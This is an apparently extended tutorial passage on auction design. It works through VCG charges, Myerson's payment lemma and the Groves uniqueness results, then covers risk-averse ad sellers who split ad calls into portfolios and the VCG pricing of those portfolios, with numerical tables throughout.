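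Values must also be private, as in the single-item auction. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, gives the example of a painting that could be an old master or a copy. If bidders have different information about which it is, no bidder alone can report the right number. Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, observe that bidders also often learn what goods are worth only after receiving them. In their version of VCG, the seller learns over repeated auctions, and truthfulness holds only approximately.

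The case for honest reporting under VCG assumes that a bidder's surplus is its value minus its payment, and that a dollar matters equally to the bidder whatever it wins. A tight budget breaks this assumption. If D had only 5 to spend, an honest report would result in a bill of 8, which D could not pay. D would do better to ask for one unit and get it free.

Finally, the seller has to find the true maximum in step 2. If the seller might miss the best outcome, a bidder could gain by misreporting to steer it towards a better one. A mistake in step 3 is less harmful to truthfulness because, although it makes the charge too high or too low, the bidder cannot affect the amount as long as the seller ignores the bidder's report in that step.

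As with a single item, each bidder must also act alone, and it must bid under only one name.

### VCG charges for ad slots

In the earlier example, two slots bring 200 and 199 clicks an hour, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. Total value is greatest when the $10 advertiser gets the first slot and the $4 advertiser gets the second, which yields $2,000 + $796 = $2,796 an hour.

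| Advertiser | Best total for the others without it | Total for the others with it | Charge per hour | Charge per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,198 | 796 | $402 | $2.01 |
| $4 | 2,398 | 2,000 | $398 | $2.00 |
| $2 | 2,796 | 2,796 | $0 | none |

If the $10 advertiser were absent, the other two would each move up a place. The $4 advertiser would gain one click, worth $4, and the $2 advertiser would gain 199 clicks, worth $398. The $10 advertiser's charge is the sum of these two amounts, $402.

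With VCG charges, the top advertiser keeps 2,000 − 402 = $1,598 an hour. If it lowered its bid to $3 and dropped to the second slot, it would keep 1,990 − 398 = $1,592, because it would lose a click worth $10 and pay only $4 less. Under the generalized second-price rule, the same move raised its surplus from $1,200 to $1,592.

### Why charges belong to bidders

The two advertisers pay nearly the same price per click, but VCG charges can differ much more, even for identical items. Suppose three units are for sale. D again values two units at 10 and 9, C values one at 8, and E values one at 7. D wins two and C wins one. If either winner were absent, E would get a unit, so each winner pays 7 in total. D therefore pays 3.50 per unit, while C pays 7.

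Bidders who win the same quantity can also pay different amounts. In the earlier example with two units and only D and C bidding, if D values its second unit at 7 instead of 9, each bidder wins one unit. C pays 7, because it keeps D from winning a second unit. D pays nothing, because C has no use for a second unit.

Vickrey objected that his scheme favoured larger traders in this way and gave firms a reason to merge. If C and D merged in the three-unit sale, they would win all three units and displace only E, so together they would pay 7 instead of 14.

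Groves noticed the same feature in the company model. The price each division pays per unit of resource, which is its charge divided by the amount it receives, generally differs between divisions, as does the formula for calculating it. Groves compared this to a monopolist who charges each customer differently. When all the divisions are alike, they face the same formula, which gives a quantity discount.

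With different items, there may be no sensible way to divide the charge at all. Suppose two bidders report these values for items X and Y:

| | X only | Y only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 10 | 3 | 12 |
| Bidder 2 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The best outcome gives X to bidder 1 and Y to bidder 2, for a total value of 16. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would have both items and a value of 14 instead of 6, so bidder 1 pays 8. This is more than bidder 2's bid of 5 for X, because losing X also means losing the extra value of having the pair. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would have both items and a value of 12 instead of 10, so bidder 2 pays 2, which is less than bidder 1's bid of 3 for Y.

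Lahaie and Lubin write that "VCG payments are not prices." A price list shows what every possible purchase costs, while a VCG charge applies to one bidder and the outcome the seller chose. The charge can even depend on how the seller breaks a tie. If C valued its unit at 9 in the two-unit sale, the total value would be 19 whether D got both units or C and D got one each. D would pay 9 for two units or nothing for one, and its surplus would be 10 either way.

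A seller can still use prices to find the VCG charges without asking bidders for their complete valuations. Lahaie and Lubin design auctions in which the seller adjusts a set of prices until they would clear the market both with every bidder present and with any one bidder missing. The seller can then calculate every VCG charge from those prices. Lahaie and Lubin tested the method on a simulated auction of loans based on summary statistics of bids at the Bank of England. With rising prices, it took as many rounds as an auction that found only ordinary market-clearing prices, while with falling prices it typically took 11% more rounds.

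### One private number per bidder

D's preferences involve two numbers, its values for a first and a second unit, whereas an advertiser who values every click equally has only its value per click. For bidders with a single value like this, Myerson's lemma describes every truthful rule, including those that do not maximize total value.

Hold the other bids fixed, and let x(b) be the share a bidder gets when it bids b. The share can be a number of clicks, a fraction of a day's ad calls or a probability of winning. The rule is truthful exactly when two conditions hold:

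1. The share x(b) never falls as b rises.
2. The payment is p(b) = p(0) + b·x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(z) dz.

The only part of the payments left to choose is p(0), the amount a bidder pays if it bids zero. It must not depend on the bidder's own bid, and it is zero if bidders who get nothing pay nothing. Myerson proved the result for a single object, using each bidder's average chance of winning against rivals whose values it does not know. Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2020) gives the version used here, which holds for every set of rival bids.

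To see where the conditions come from, compare a high value H with a low value L. A bidder with value H must not gain by bidding L, and a bidder with value L must not gain by bidding H. Together, these requirements give

L·[x(H) − x(L)] ≤ p(H) − p(L) ≤ H·[x(H) − x(L)].

Since H is greater than L, this is possible only if x(H) is at least x(L). As the two values move closer together, the upper and lower limits on the extra payment converge, so the bidder must pay for each small increase in share at a price per unit equal to the bid at which it gains that increase. Adding up these amounts from a bid of zero gives the payment formula.

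For the top ad slot, pricing each click at the lowest bid that wins it gives the VCG charge. With rivals bidding $4 and $2, the $10 advertiser gets no clicks if it bids below $2, 199 clicks if it bids between $2 and $4, and 200 if it bids above $4. It therefore pays $2 for each of the first 199 clicks and $4 for the last one, or 398 + 4 = $402.

The lemma also works for a seller who wants to divide a resource. Return to A, B and C, who value a full day of ad calls at 10, 9 and 8, and suppose the seller gives each a share equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids. A bidder's share rises with its bid, so a truthful payment rule exists. If A bids b, its share is b/(b + 17), and the formula gives

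p = 10 × 10/27 − ∫₀¹⁰ z/(z + 17) dz ≈ 1.57.

| Bidder | Share | Payment | Unit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.0% | 1.57 | 4.23 |
| B | 33.3% | 1.30 | 3.90 |
| C | 29.6% | 1.05 | 3.53 |

Each bidder again has its own unit price, but this time the bidder with the largest share pays the most per unit. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, unlike under Kelly's rule. But the total value is 9.07 out of a possible 10, because B and C get shares that would be worth more to A.

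### Why an efficient truthful rule has to be a Groves rule

A seller who wants to replace VCG charges with another truthful and efficient rule must still use payments that follow the Groves formula. Laffont and Green (1977) proved this in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* for any rule that makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy and always produces an efficient outcome. Vickrey had earlier tried to make his own scheme cheaper and found that every change either needed outside information about the right price or gave traders a reason to lie again.

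The two-unit sale shows why. Suppose the seller knows that C values a unit at 8, but D's value for a second unit could be anything from 0 to 10. An efficient rule gives D the second unit if D values it at more than 8. If the extra charge for that unit were 8.50, a D who valued it at 8.25 would report less than 8 to avoid buying it. If the charge were 7.50, a D who valued it at 7.75 would report more than 8 to get it. The extra charge must therefore be 8 for D to report truthfully. The term hᵢ still allows the seller to add a fixed fee that D pays whatever it reports.

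The argument works only if D's possible values for a second unit come close to 8 from both above and below. If the seller knew that D's second unit was worth either 7 or 9, any extra charge between 7 and 9 would keep truthful bidding optimal for D and the allocation efficient.

Laffont and Green's proof allowed bidders to have any valuation, or any continuous one, which left open whether a seller who knew more about the bidders could do better. Holmström showed that this extra knowledge usually doesn't help. The Groves formula remains the only option whenever any possible valuation can change smoothly into any other through valuations that are also possible. This includes every case where the average of any two possible valuations is also possible.

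Holmström also constructed an exception in which one person's valuation has a sharp kink at their favorite decision. The scheme can then pay that person more for reporting a higher number, because they would lose more from a false report than they would gain from the extra payment.

If losing bidders must neither pay nor receive anything, the fixed fee has to be zero. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that VCG is then the only possibility, provided a bidder might value everything at zero. Holmström regarded uniqueness as bad news, because a seller who insists on both efficiency and truthful bidding has to accept the drawbacks of Groves payments. For example, these payments may not cover the cost of a public project, and they raise very little money in some package auctions.

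Accepting a weaker form of truthfulness has only a limited effect on revenue. Suppose bidders' values are independent and each bidder does what is best on average, given what it expects from the others. Ausubel and Milgrom show that if the outcome is always efficient and losers pay nothing, each bidder's expected payment is the same as under VCG. This is why first-price and second-price auctions had the same average price in Vickrey's example.

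## Why a risk-averse seller divides its sales

A seller who cares only about average revenue prefers A's 10 cents per ad call to C's certain 8. But A's figure depends on an estimated response rate of 5%, and a seller with bills to pay might accept a slightly lower average in return for less risk. It can divide its ad calls among A, B and C, much as an investor divides money between stocks and bonds.

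### Measuring risk

Suppose the seller has 10,000 ad calls to sell in a day. Selling them all to A would bring in $1,000 on average, to B $900, and to C $800. In hundreds of dollars, these amounts are again 10, 9 and 8.

Variance measures how far an amount tends to fall from its average, using the average squared distance. If A's revenue is equally likely to be 8 or 12, both outcomes are 2 away from the average of 10, so the variance is 4. Its square root, 2, is the standard deviation. Let B's revenue be equally likely to be 7 or 11, so its variance is also 4. C's variance is 0.

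Covariance measures whether two amounts tend to be high or low together. It is the average, over all outcomes, of A's difference from its average multiplied by B's. The covariance of A and B is 4 if they always do well on the same days, −4 if one always does well when the other does badly, and 0 if their results are independent.

A risk-averse seller prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. In *Revenue Variance Minimization*, Bojko, McAfee and colleagues (2024) give as examples governments that need auction revenue to fund public spending and firms that want steady cash flow. In *Identification and Estimation of Seller Risk Aversion in Ascending Auctions*, Gimenes, Qi and Srisuma (2025) found some evidence of risk aversion in auctions of foreclosed property in São Paulo, where the sellers were lenders and the state court. A risk-averse seller should set a lower reserve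 price to reduce the chance of not selling, and these sellers' reserve prices were lower than a model of risk-neutral sellers predicted. A model with risk aversion fitted the prices much better.

### The mean-variance objective

Gopalakrishnan, Bax and colleagues (2015), in *Portfolio Allocation for Sellers in Online Advertising*, apply a standard method from finance to ad calls. The seller chooses the shares that maximize

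risk-adjusted value = expected value − q × variance,

where q measures its aversion to risk. If offer i gets share wᵢ and would be worth μᵢ on average with all the ad calls, this is

Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ − q Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ.

Here σᵢⱼ is the covariance between offers i and j, or the variance of offer i when i = j. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. The notation follows Li and colleagues. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues instead multiply expected revenue by q, so a higher q in their paper means less aversion to risk.

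A risk-neutral seller has q = 0. Its objective is then a weighted average of 10, 9 and 8, which is greatest when A gets everything.

Now let q be ½, and suppose the results of A and B are independent. Giving everything to A is worth 10 − ½ × 4 = 8, the same as C's certain 8. But if A gets only a share a, its contribution is 10a − 2a², because variance is proportional to the square of the share. Increasing A's share therefore adds value at a rate of 10 − 4a, which falls as the share grows. The rate for B is 9 − 4b, where b is B's share, and the rate for C is always 8. The seller should increase the shares of A and B until both rates fall to 8, which gives A half, B a quarter and C the remaining quarter.

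| Allocation | Expected value | Variance | Risk-adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| All to B | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| All to C | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Half each to A and B | 9.5 | 2 | 8.5 |
| A 50%, B 25%, C 25% | 9.25 | 1.25 | 8.625 |

Compared with selling everything to A, the best division lowers expected value by 0.75, or $75, and cuts the variance by more than two thirds.

A seller that is only slightly risk-averse, with q at ⅛ or less, sells everything to A, because moving even one ad call to B would lose more expected value than the reduction in risk is worth. C gets a share only when q is above ⅜.

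Covariance can matter as much as variance. If A and B had a covariance of 2 instead of 0, the best division at q = ½ would give half to A and half to C. B offers more than C on average, but it would get nothing because it tends to do badly on the same days as A.

### Uncertainty about the response rate and randomness around it

A's revenue can differ from $1,000 for two reasons. The true response rate may not be 5%, which Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call uncertainty. Even if it is 5%, 10,000 ad calls are unlikely to produce exactly 500 clicks, which they call randomness. They compare uncertainty to drawing a coin from a bag of uneven coins, and randomness to tossing that same coin for every ad call.

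Suppose a seller gives k ad calls to an ad that pays b per response. The ad's response rate is p, and the seller's estimate of p has standard deviation σ.

- An error in the estimate affects every ad call in the same direction. If the true rate is lower by some amount, revenue falls by k × b times that amount. Variance squares this, so uncertainty contributes k²b²σ².
- The luck of each ad call is independent of the others, so their variances simply add up. A single ad call has a variance of b²p(1 − p), and randomness contributes kb²p(1 − p).

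The total is approximately

variance = k²b²σ² + kb²p(1 − p).

(The bid appears in both terms, so a bidder who changes its bid also changes its measured variance.)

For A, b is $2.00 and p is 5%. Let σ be one percentage point. A would bring in $800 at a true rate of 4% and $1,200 at 6%, which are the outcomes of 8 and 12 used above. The next table shows the two kinds of variance in squared dollars.

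| Ad calls | Expected revenue | Variance from uncertainty | Variance from randomness | Standard deviation as a share of expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 | 4 | 19 | 48% |
| 1,000 | $100 | 400 | 190 | 24% |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | 40,000 | 1,900 | 20% |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | 4,000,000 | 19,000 | 20% |

With more ad calls, good and bad luck cancel out, but the error in the estimate remains. The allocation example could therefore leave out randomness, which makes up less than 5% of A's variance at 10,000 ad calls.

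The seller can reduce uncertainty by collecting more data. If it estimates p from v earlier ad calls, then σ² = p(1 − p)/v, and the ratio of the variance from uncertainty to the variance from randomness is k/v. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues give the example of an ad that has had nine times as many learning ad calls as it is about to receive, for which uncertainty makes up about 10% of the variance. A's standard deviation of one percentage point means that it has had only about 475 earlier ad calls.

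Response rates take longer to estimate when responses are rare. In *Comparing predicted prices in auctions for online advertising*, Bax, Kuratti and colleagues (2011) calculate that after 10,000 ad calls, the typical error in an ad's estimated response rate is about 8% of the true rate if that rate is 1%, and about 25% if it is 0.1%. Purchases are usually rarer than clicks, so offers that pay only for a purchase are usually riskier for the seller than offers that pay for a click.

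### What dividing the ad calls does to each part

Suppose r ads have the same expected revenue and independent estimation errors. Write α for the uncertainty term and β for the randomness term of a single ad call. If one ad gets all k ad calls, the variance is k²α + kβ. If each ad gets k/r of them, the total is

r × (k/r)² × α + r × (k/r) × β = k²α/r + kβ.

Dividing the ad calls among r ads cuts the variance due to uncertainty to 1/r of its original value and leaves the variance due to randomness unchanged. If ten independent ads like A shared the 10,000 ad calls, the total variance would fall from 41,900 to 5,900, with 4,000 from uncertainty and 1,900 from randomness. The standard deviation would fall from about $205 to $77, with no loss of expected revenue.

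The errors may not be independent in practice. Sellers often estimate a new ad's response rate partly from the results of similar ads, so one mistake can affect a whole group. If the errors of the ten ads had a correlation of ½, dividing the ad calls would leave 55% of the uncertainty, instead of the 10% left when errors are independent. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest measuring the correlation by checking whether early estimates for related ads with long records were wrong in the same direction.

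### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Dividing sales normally lowers expected revenue, as in the example with A, B and C. But Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that it can raise actual revenue, because the offer with the highest estimate tends to be one the seller has overestimated.

*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) illustrates this with two ads that both have a true click rate of 0.5. A model independently estimates each ad's rate at either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but at least one is 0.6 three times out of four, so the higher estimate averages 0.55.

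The overestimate grows with the number of candidates and the size of the errors. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. An advertiser like C, who pays for every ad call, would be in the same position against nine pay-per-click ads of equal value. McAfee (2011) points out in *The Design of Advertising Exchanges* that when real exchanges choose the highest estimate, they systematically favor the offers that are hardest to estimate.

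If every estimate is equally accurate, the ad with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even if that estimate is too high. Bax and colleagues show that the seller loses revenue when some estimates are less accurate than others. In their model, with at least three offers, the seller can earn more by subtracting a small multiple of each estimate's standard deviation before comparing the estimates. They report that, without corrections, the gap between estimated and actual revenue on Yahoo's Right Media Exchange would have been about 20% for winning ads that paid per action, such as a purchase, and less than 10% for those that paid per click.

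### The 2015 simulation

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues simulated a market with 20 ads. Advertisers paid $1 per click for ten of them, which had response rates of about 0.1%, and $10 per action for the other ten, which had rates of about 0.01%. Both kinds were worth an average of a tenth of a cent per ad call, and the true values of individual ads had a standard deviation of 10% around that average.

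In each run, the program showed every ad 100,000 times and counted the responses. It then combined the count with a prior, which is an assumption about which response rates are likely before any data come in. They tried three:

- The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.
- The approximate prior treats every rate within four standard deviations of the true average as equally likely, and rules out the rest.
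- The exact prior is the distribution from which the program drew the rates, which no real seller would know.

The program used these estimates to choose a portfolio, then compared the portfolio's true expected revenue with that of the single ad with the highest estimate. It repeated this comparison for many values of q, and each result is an average over 10,000 runs.

With the uniform and approximate priors, portfolios could earn more than the single winner. No such gain was reported with the exact prior, which is to be expected because an exact prior already discounts lucky results by the right amount. The ad with the highest estimate therefore has the highest expected revenue.

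A rough calculation from these settings explains the gain. In 100,000 ad calls, a typical pay-per-click ad gets 100 clicks, give or take 10. A typical pay-per-action ad gets 10 actions, give or take 3, so luck has a much larger effect on its estimate. On the raw counts, the best-looking of the ten pay-per-action ads seems about 50% better than average but is really about 5% better. The best-looking pay-per-click ad seems 22% better and is really 11% better. A seller who picks the highest estimate usually takes the pay-per-action ad, while a seller who penalizes variance gives more ad calls to the pay-per-click ad.

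So the extra revenue comes from correcting bad estimates, and a seller could also get it by improving the estimates directly. The adjustment by Bax and colleagues does this and can change which ad wins. Fan and colleagues instead shrink all the estimates towards their average. That makes the predicted click rates of the chosen ads more accurate but doesn't change the ranking, so it wouldn't help a seller who had picked the wrong ad.

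The result comes only from a simulation in which the bids never change and the seller collects every bid in full. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues do not model how advertisers would respond, but they ask whether some would gain by switching from paying per action to paying per click. Li and colleagues use VCG charges to address the separate problem of what each advertiser should pay for its share.

Overestimating a new ad's install rate can increase revenue by raising prices. Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili (2025), in *Auctions Meet Bandits*, studied a large Asian app store that sells one sponsored position per search term in a second-price auction. The store ranks ads using random draws from its current beliefs about their install rates, so new ads get some ad calls while it learns about them. The researchers inferred advertisers' values from their bids, then estimated how different starting beliefs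 about new ads would affect total value and revenue. Assuming an install rate of 0.2% gave the greatest total value, but assuming 10% gave about 32% more revenue, although the median new ad had a rate of only 0.13%. Overrated new ads often came second, which raised the price the winner paid.

### Reducing risk through the payment rule

Even a seller with a single item and no uncertainty about clicks faces some risk, because it doesn't know the bidders' values. It can reduce this risk by changing what each bidder pays, without changing who wins. Bojko and colleagues compare three auctions with two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their own bid.

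| Format | Average revenue | Variance of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 1/3 | 0.056 |
| All-pay | 1/3 | 0.044 |
| First-price | 1/3 | 0.014 |

In the first-price auction, a winner with a value of 0.8 always bids and pays 0.4. In the second-price auction, the same winner pays the other bidder's value, which could be anything from 0 to 0.8 and averages 0.4. Waehrer, Harstad and Rothkopf proved in 1998 that, among efficient auctions of one item that never charge anyone more than their value, having the winner pay its own bid gives the seller's revenue the lowest possible variance.

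Bojko and colleagues show that this is no longer true with several items. Suppose three such bidders each want one of two identical items. If both winners pay the third-highest bid, which is the VCG charge here, the variance of revenue is 0.15. If they pay their own bids, it is about 0.014. A rule that charges the highest bidder more when the second-highest pays less can reduce the variance to about 0.005 without charging anyone more than their value.

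The variance of revenue can even be zero. If the second-highest value is s, the seller can charge the highest bidder (2 − s)/4 and the second-highest s/4, so revenue is always ½. But with values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the highest bidder would pay 0.45 for an item it values at 0.3. Bidders would accept this rule only because they gain on average.

Under these low-variance rules, truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy, and uncertain response rates remain a risk. If A pays only for clicks, a low response rate reduces the seller's revenue whether A pays its own bid or B's. Charging A for every ad call would shift that risk from the seller to A. A seller who wants to keep both pay-per-click offers and truthful bidding can still reduce the risk by dividing its ad calls.

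## VCG charges for a portfolio of offers

A seller that divides its ad calls among A, B and C still has to decide what each of them pays. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues ended their work on portfolios by asking what the second price could be when there are several winners. They suggested VCG pricing as one answer, but said another truthful rule might bring in more revenue.

Unmodified VCG does not fit this problem because it picks the outcome with the greatest total value to the participants, and none of the advertisers cares how much the seller's revenue varies. If each advertiser values every ad call equally, VCG gives A the whole day. Li and colleagues solve this by adding a fictitious participant who cares only about the seller's risk.

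### The risk participant

The mechanism has the three ingredients that VCG always needs, which are a set of outcomes, a report from each participant and a rule for choosing:

1. An outcome is a list of shares, w₁ to wₙ, one for each offer. No share is negative, and they add up to 1, so the seller cannot hold any ad calls back.
2. Offer i reports one number, μᵢ, its expected value for all the ad calls. The mechanism takes a share wᵢ to be worth wᵢμᵢ to that advertiser.
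3. The risk participant reports −q Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ, which is minus q times the variance of the whole portfolio.

The seller then chooses the shares that maximize the sum of these reports. That sum is the risk-adjusted value from the portfolio problem, so finding the VCG outcome is the same calculation as finding the risk-averse seller's portfolio.

In other VCG sales of a divisible good, bidders may share it because each values the first portion more than later ones. Here each advertiser's value is linear in its share, so the risk participant is the only reason to divide the good.

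Adding a participant to represent the organizer's interests is an older technique. Nisan uses it for a government deciding whether to build a bridge. The citizens' reports leave out the construction cost, so Nisan adds a player called "government" whose value for building is minus the cost. The reserve price in the single-item sale worked the same way, because the seller counted as one of the other participants and valued the unsold item at 9.50.

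Nisan and Ronen (2011) describe the general form in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*. A seller can give some bidders more weight than others and can add any fixed function of the outcome to the bidders' total. They interpret this function as the mechanism's own preferences. These rules are called affine maximizers, and all of them are truthful with suitable payments. Nisan cites a theorem by Kevin Roberts that no other truthful rules exist when there are at least three outcomes and bidders might value them in any way. Advertisers who report a single number are much more restricted, so a seller of ad calls has other truthful rules to choose from, including the proportional shares priced with Myerson's lemma.

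### The payment formula

Let w* be the chosen shares. Each advertiser pays the usual VCG charge, with the risk participant now counted among the others:

pᵢ = (best risk-adjusted value when wᵢ = 0) − (risk-adjusted value at w* − wᵢ*μᵢ).

The second bracket subtracts the advertiser's own value from the total, leaving its rivals' value minus the full cost of risk. The charge is a Groves payment with Clarke's choice of h, so the general proof of truthfulness applies as long as the bids do not change the variances.

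Li and colleagues subtract wᵢ*μᵢ in the main text, but the formula in their appendix, which restates the mechanism in numbers of ad calls, omits this term. Without it, every charge would be zero or negative. The seller would pay each advertiser the amount it adds to the total, and an advertiser could receive more by exaggerating its bid.

### Three offers worth 10, 9 and 8

Let A, B and C again have expected values of 10, 9 and 8 for a day's 10,000 ad calls, in hundreds of dollars. C no longer pays for every ad call. It now bids $1.60 per click with a response rate of 5%, which is still worth 8 cents per ad call but is as risky as the other two. Each offer has a variance of 4, their results are independent, and q is 1. The seller therefore maximizes

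10a + 9b + 8c − 4(a² + b² + c²),

where a, b and c are the shares.

Increasing A's share adds value at a rate of 10 − 8a. The rates for B and C are 9 − 8b and 8 − 8c. As before, the best division makes the rates equal. Adding the three rates gives 27 − 8 = 19, so each is 19/3, or about 6.33. The shares follow:

- a = (10 − 6.33)/8 = 0.458
- b = (9 − 6.33)/8 = 0.333
- c = (8 − 6.33)/8 = 0.208

To find the charges, the seller solves the problem three more times, leaving out a different offer each time. The tables round only the final figures.

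| Offers present | Shares of A, B and C | Expected value | Cost of risk | Risk-adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.458, 0.333, 0.208 | 9.250 | 1.458 | 7.792 |
| B and C | 0, 0.563, 0.438 | 8.563 | 2.031 | 6.531 |
| A and C | 0.625, 0, 0.375 | 9.250 | 2.125 | 7.125 |
| A and B | 0.563, 0.438, 0 | 9.563 | 2.031 | 7.531 |

A's share is worth 0.458 × 10 = 4.583 to it. The others therefore get 7.792 − 4.583 = 3.208 with A present and could get 6.531 without it. A pays the difference, 3.323. The same steps give the other two charges.

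| Offer | Value of its share | Payment | Surplus | Unit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.583 | 3.323 | 1.260 | 7.25 |
| B | 3.000 | 2.333 | 0.667 | 7.00 |
| C | 1.667 | 1.406 | 0.260 | 6.75 |

The seller collects 7.06 in total, or about $706. All three unit prices are below the lowest bid of 8, so none equals anyone's bid.

The charges are this low partly because each advertiser gets credit for making the portfolio less risky. When A joins, B loses ad calls worth 2.063 to it and C loses ad calls worth 1.833. But spreading the sale over three offers instead of two lowers the cost of risk from 2.031 to 1.458, so the risk participant gains 0.573. A pays the harm minus the benefit, or 2.063 + 1.833 − 0.573 = 3.323.

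The formula also produces a charge for the risk participant, though nobody pays it. Without this participant, the seller would give everything to A, and the advertisers would have a total value of 10. With it, they have 9.25, so the charge is 0.75. Li and colleagues describe this charge as the expected revenue that the seller gives up by being risk-averse, but that would be true only if winners paid their bids. Under VCG, a risk-neutral seller would collect B's 9 and this one collects 7.06, so risk aversion reduces its revenue by 1.94.

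### From a payment to a price per click

An advertiser that pays per click needs a price for each click, but the VCG charge covers its whole allocation. Li and colleagues convert the charge by dividing it by the number of ad calls the advertiser receives, then by the estimated response rate. Advertiser A pays $332.29 for 4,583 ad calls, or 7.25 cents each. At a response rate of 5%, that comes to $1.45 per click.

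| Offer | Bid per click | Response rate | Price per ad call | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 5% | 7.25 cents | $1.45 |
| B | $3.00 | 3% | 7.00 cents | $2.33 |
| C | $1.60 | 5% | 6.75 cents | $1.35 |

Other ad auctions use the same conversion. *Auction for Double-Wide Ads* (2022) computes the harm that each ad does to the rest and divides it by the ad's click-through rate. It also notes that VCG prices take longer to compute than generalized second prices, by a factor equal to the number of ads. A portfolio seller has the same extra work, but ordinary optimization software can solve each of its problems.

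The seller still bears the risk of a low response rate, but its revenue varies less than the risk participant's report implies. That report uses the variance of the bids, and the advertisers pay less than they bid. In the example, the standard deviation of revenue is about $121 if everyone pays their bid and about $91 at the VCG prices.

### What replaces the runner-up's bid

The unit prices of 7.25, 7.00 and 6.75 follow a simple pattern, which we can see by looking at A's allocation one small slice at a time.

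Without A, B holds 0.5625 of the ad calls and C holds 0.4375. The marginal value of supply is then 4.5, whether another slice of ad calls goes to B (9 − 8 × 0.5625) or to C (8 − 8 × 0.4375). The others lose value at this rate on the first slice that A takes, so A pays for that slice at a rate of 4.5.

Later slices cost more, for two reasons. Suppose A already has a share w. B and C are equally risky, so each has given up w/2, and the next slice is worth more to them than the first one was, at a rate of 4.5 + 4w. A's own ad calls also add to the variance, and the risk participant's loss from this grows at a rate of 8w. The next slice therefore costs the others

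4.5 + 12w.

The seller keeps giving slices to A until this cost reaches A's value of 10, at w = 0.458. The cost rises linearly from 4.5 to 10, so A's average price is the midpoint, 7.25.

The same reasoning works for any offer. The first slice costs the others the marginal value of supply in that offer's absence, plus an adjustment for how the newcomer's results move with theirs. The last slice costs exactly μᵢ, because the seller stops where an offer's value equals the harm it does. In between, the cost rises in a straight line as long as the same rivals hold shares throughout, since the conditions that determine the shares are then a fixed set of linear equations. The unit price is the average of the two ends:

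unit price = ½ × (μᵢ + λ₋ᵢ + 2q × covᵢ).

Here λ₋ᵢ is the marginal value of supply without offer i, and covᵢ is the covariance between offer i and the portfolio its rivals would hold without it. In the example the covariances are zero, and the formula gives

- A: ½ × (10 + 4.5) = 7.25
- B: ½ × (9 + 5) = 7.00
- C: ½ × (8 + 5.5) = 6.75.

Myerson's lemma gives an independent check on A's average price. If A bids x and its rivals bid truthfully, A's share is (2x − 9)/24 for bids between 4.5 and 10, rising from zero at 4.5. Charging A for each slice of its share at the lowest bid that wins that slice also gives an average of 7.25.

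An advertiser's own bid appears in its unit price, as in a first-price auction, but here the bid affects only how many slices the advertiser buys, not what any given slice costs. If A bid 11, its share would rise from 0.458 to 0.542 and its unit price from 7.25 to 7.75. The extra slices would cost between 10 and 11 each but be worth only 10, so A's surplus would fall from 1.260 to 1.219. If A bid 9, its unit price would drop to 6.75, but it would lose slices that cost less than 10, and its surplus would again be 1.219.

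The covariance term matters when offers share estimation errors. Suppose A and B have a covariance of 2, while C remains independent of both.

| Offer | Share | Own value | Marginal value without it | 2q × covariance | Unit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.464 | 10 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 8.38 |
| B | 0.214 | 9 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 8.25 |
| C | 0.321 | 8 | 3.50 | 0 | 5.75 |

 

The covariance raises A's price by 1.13 cents per ad call and B's by 1.25 cents, and lowers C's by 1 cent. A and B each pay more because each adds to a risk the other already brings. C pays less because, without it, the seller would have to rely on two offers that tend to fail together, and another ad call given to either would be worth only 3.5. A negative covariance lowers an offer's own price and, if strong enough, can make the charge negative.

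### Limits on what an advertiser will buy

The slice-by-slice view also shows what happens when an advertiser wants only part of the day. Li and colleagues point out that a limit on an advertiser's share removes some outcomes from the list but leaves the payment rule unchanged. In the example with independent offers, if A will accept at most 30% of the ad calls, it buys the cheaper slices and pays 1.89 in total, or 6.30 per unit. A would not gain by inventing such a limit, since its surplus would fall from 1.260 to 1.110.

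A limit on spending is harder to handle because the seller cannot turn it directly into a limit on ad calls. The price of A's share depends on what B and C receive, and they may have budgets too. Li and colleagues suggest that the seller might have to adjust shares and prices repeatedly until they fit the budgets. Even then, an advertiser that pays per click could go over its budget if its ad got more clicks than expected.

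### How the second price returns

When q is zero, the risk participant reports zero for every outcome. A takes everything and pays 9, because the best the others could have had without A is B's 9. B and C pay nothing. Li and colleagues present this case as the link between their mechanism and the second-price rule.

The next table shows how the prices get there as the seller becomes less averse to risk, with independent offers of equal variance.

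| q × variance | Shares of A, B and C | Unit prices | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.458, 0.333, 0.208 | 7.25, 7.00, 6.75 | 7.06 |
| 2 | 0.583, 0.333, 0.083 | 8.25, 8.00, 7.75 | 8.13 |
| 1 | 0.750, 0.250, 0 | 8.67, 8.50, none | 8.63 |
| ½ or less | 1, 0, 0 | 9.00, none, none | 9.00 |

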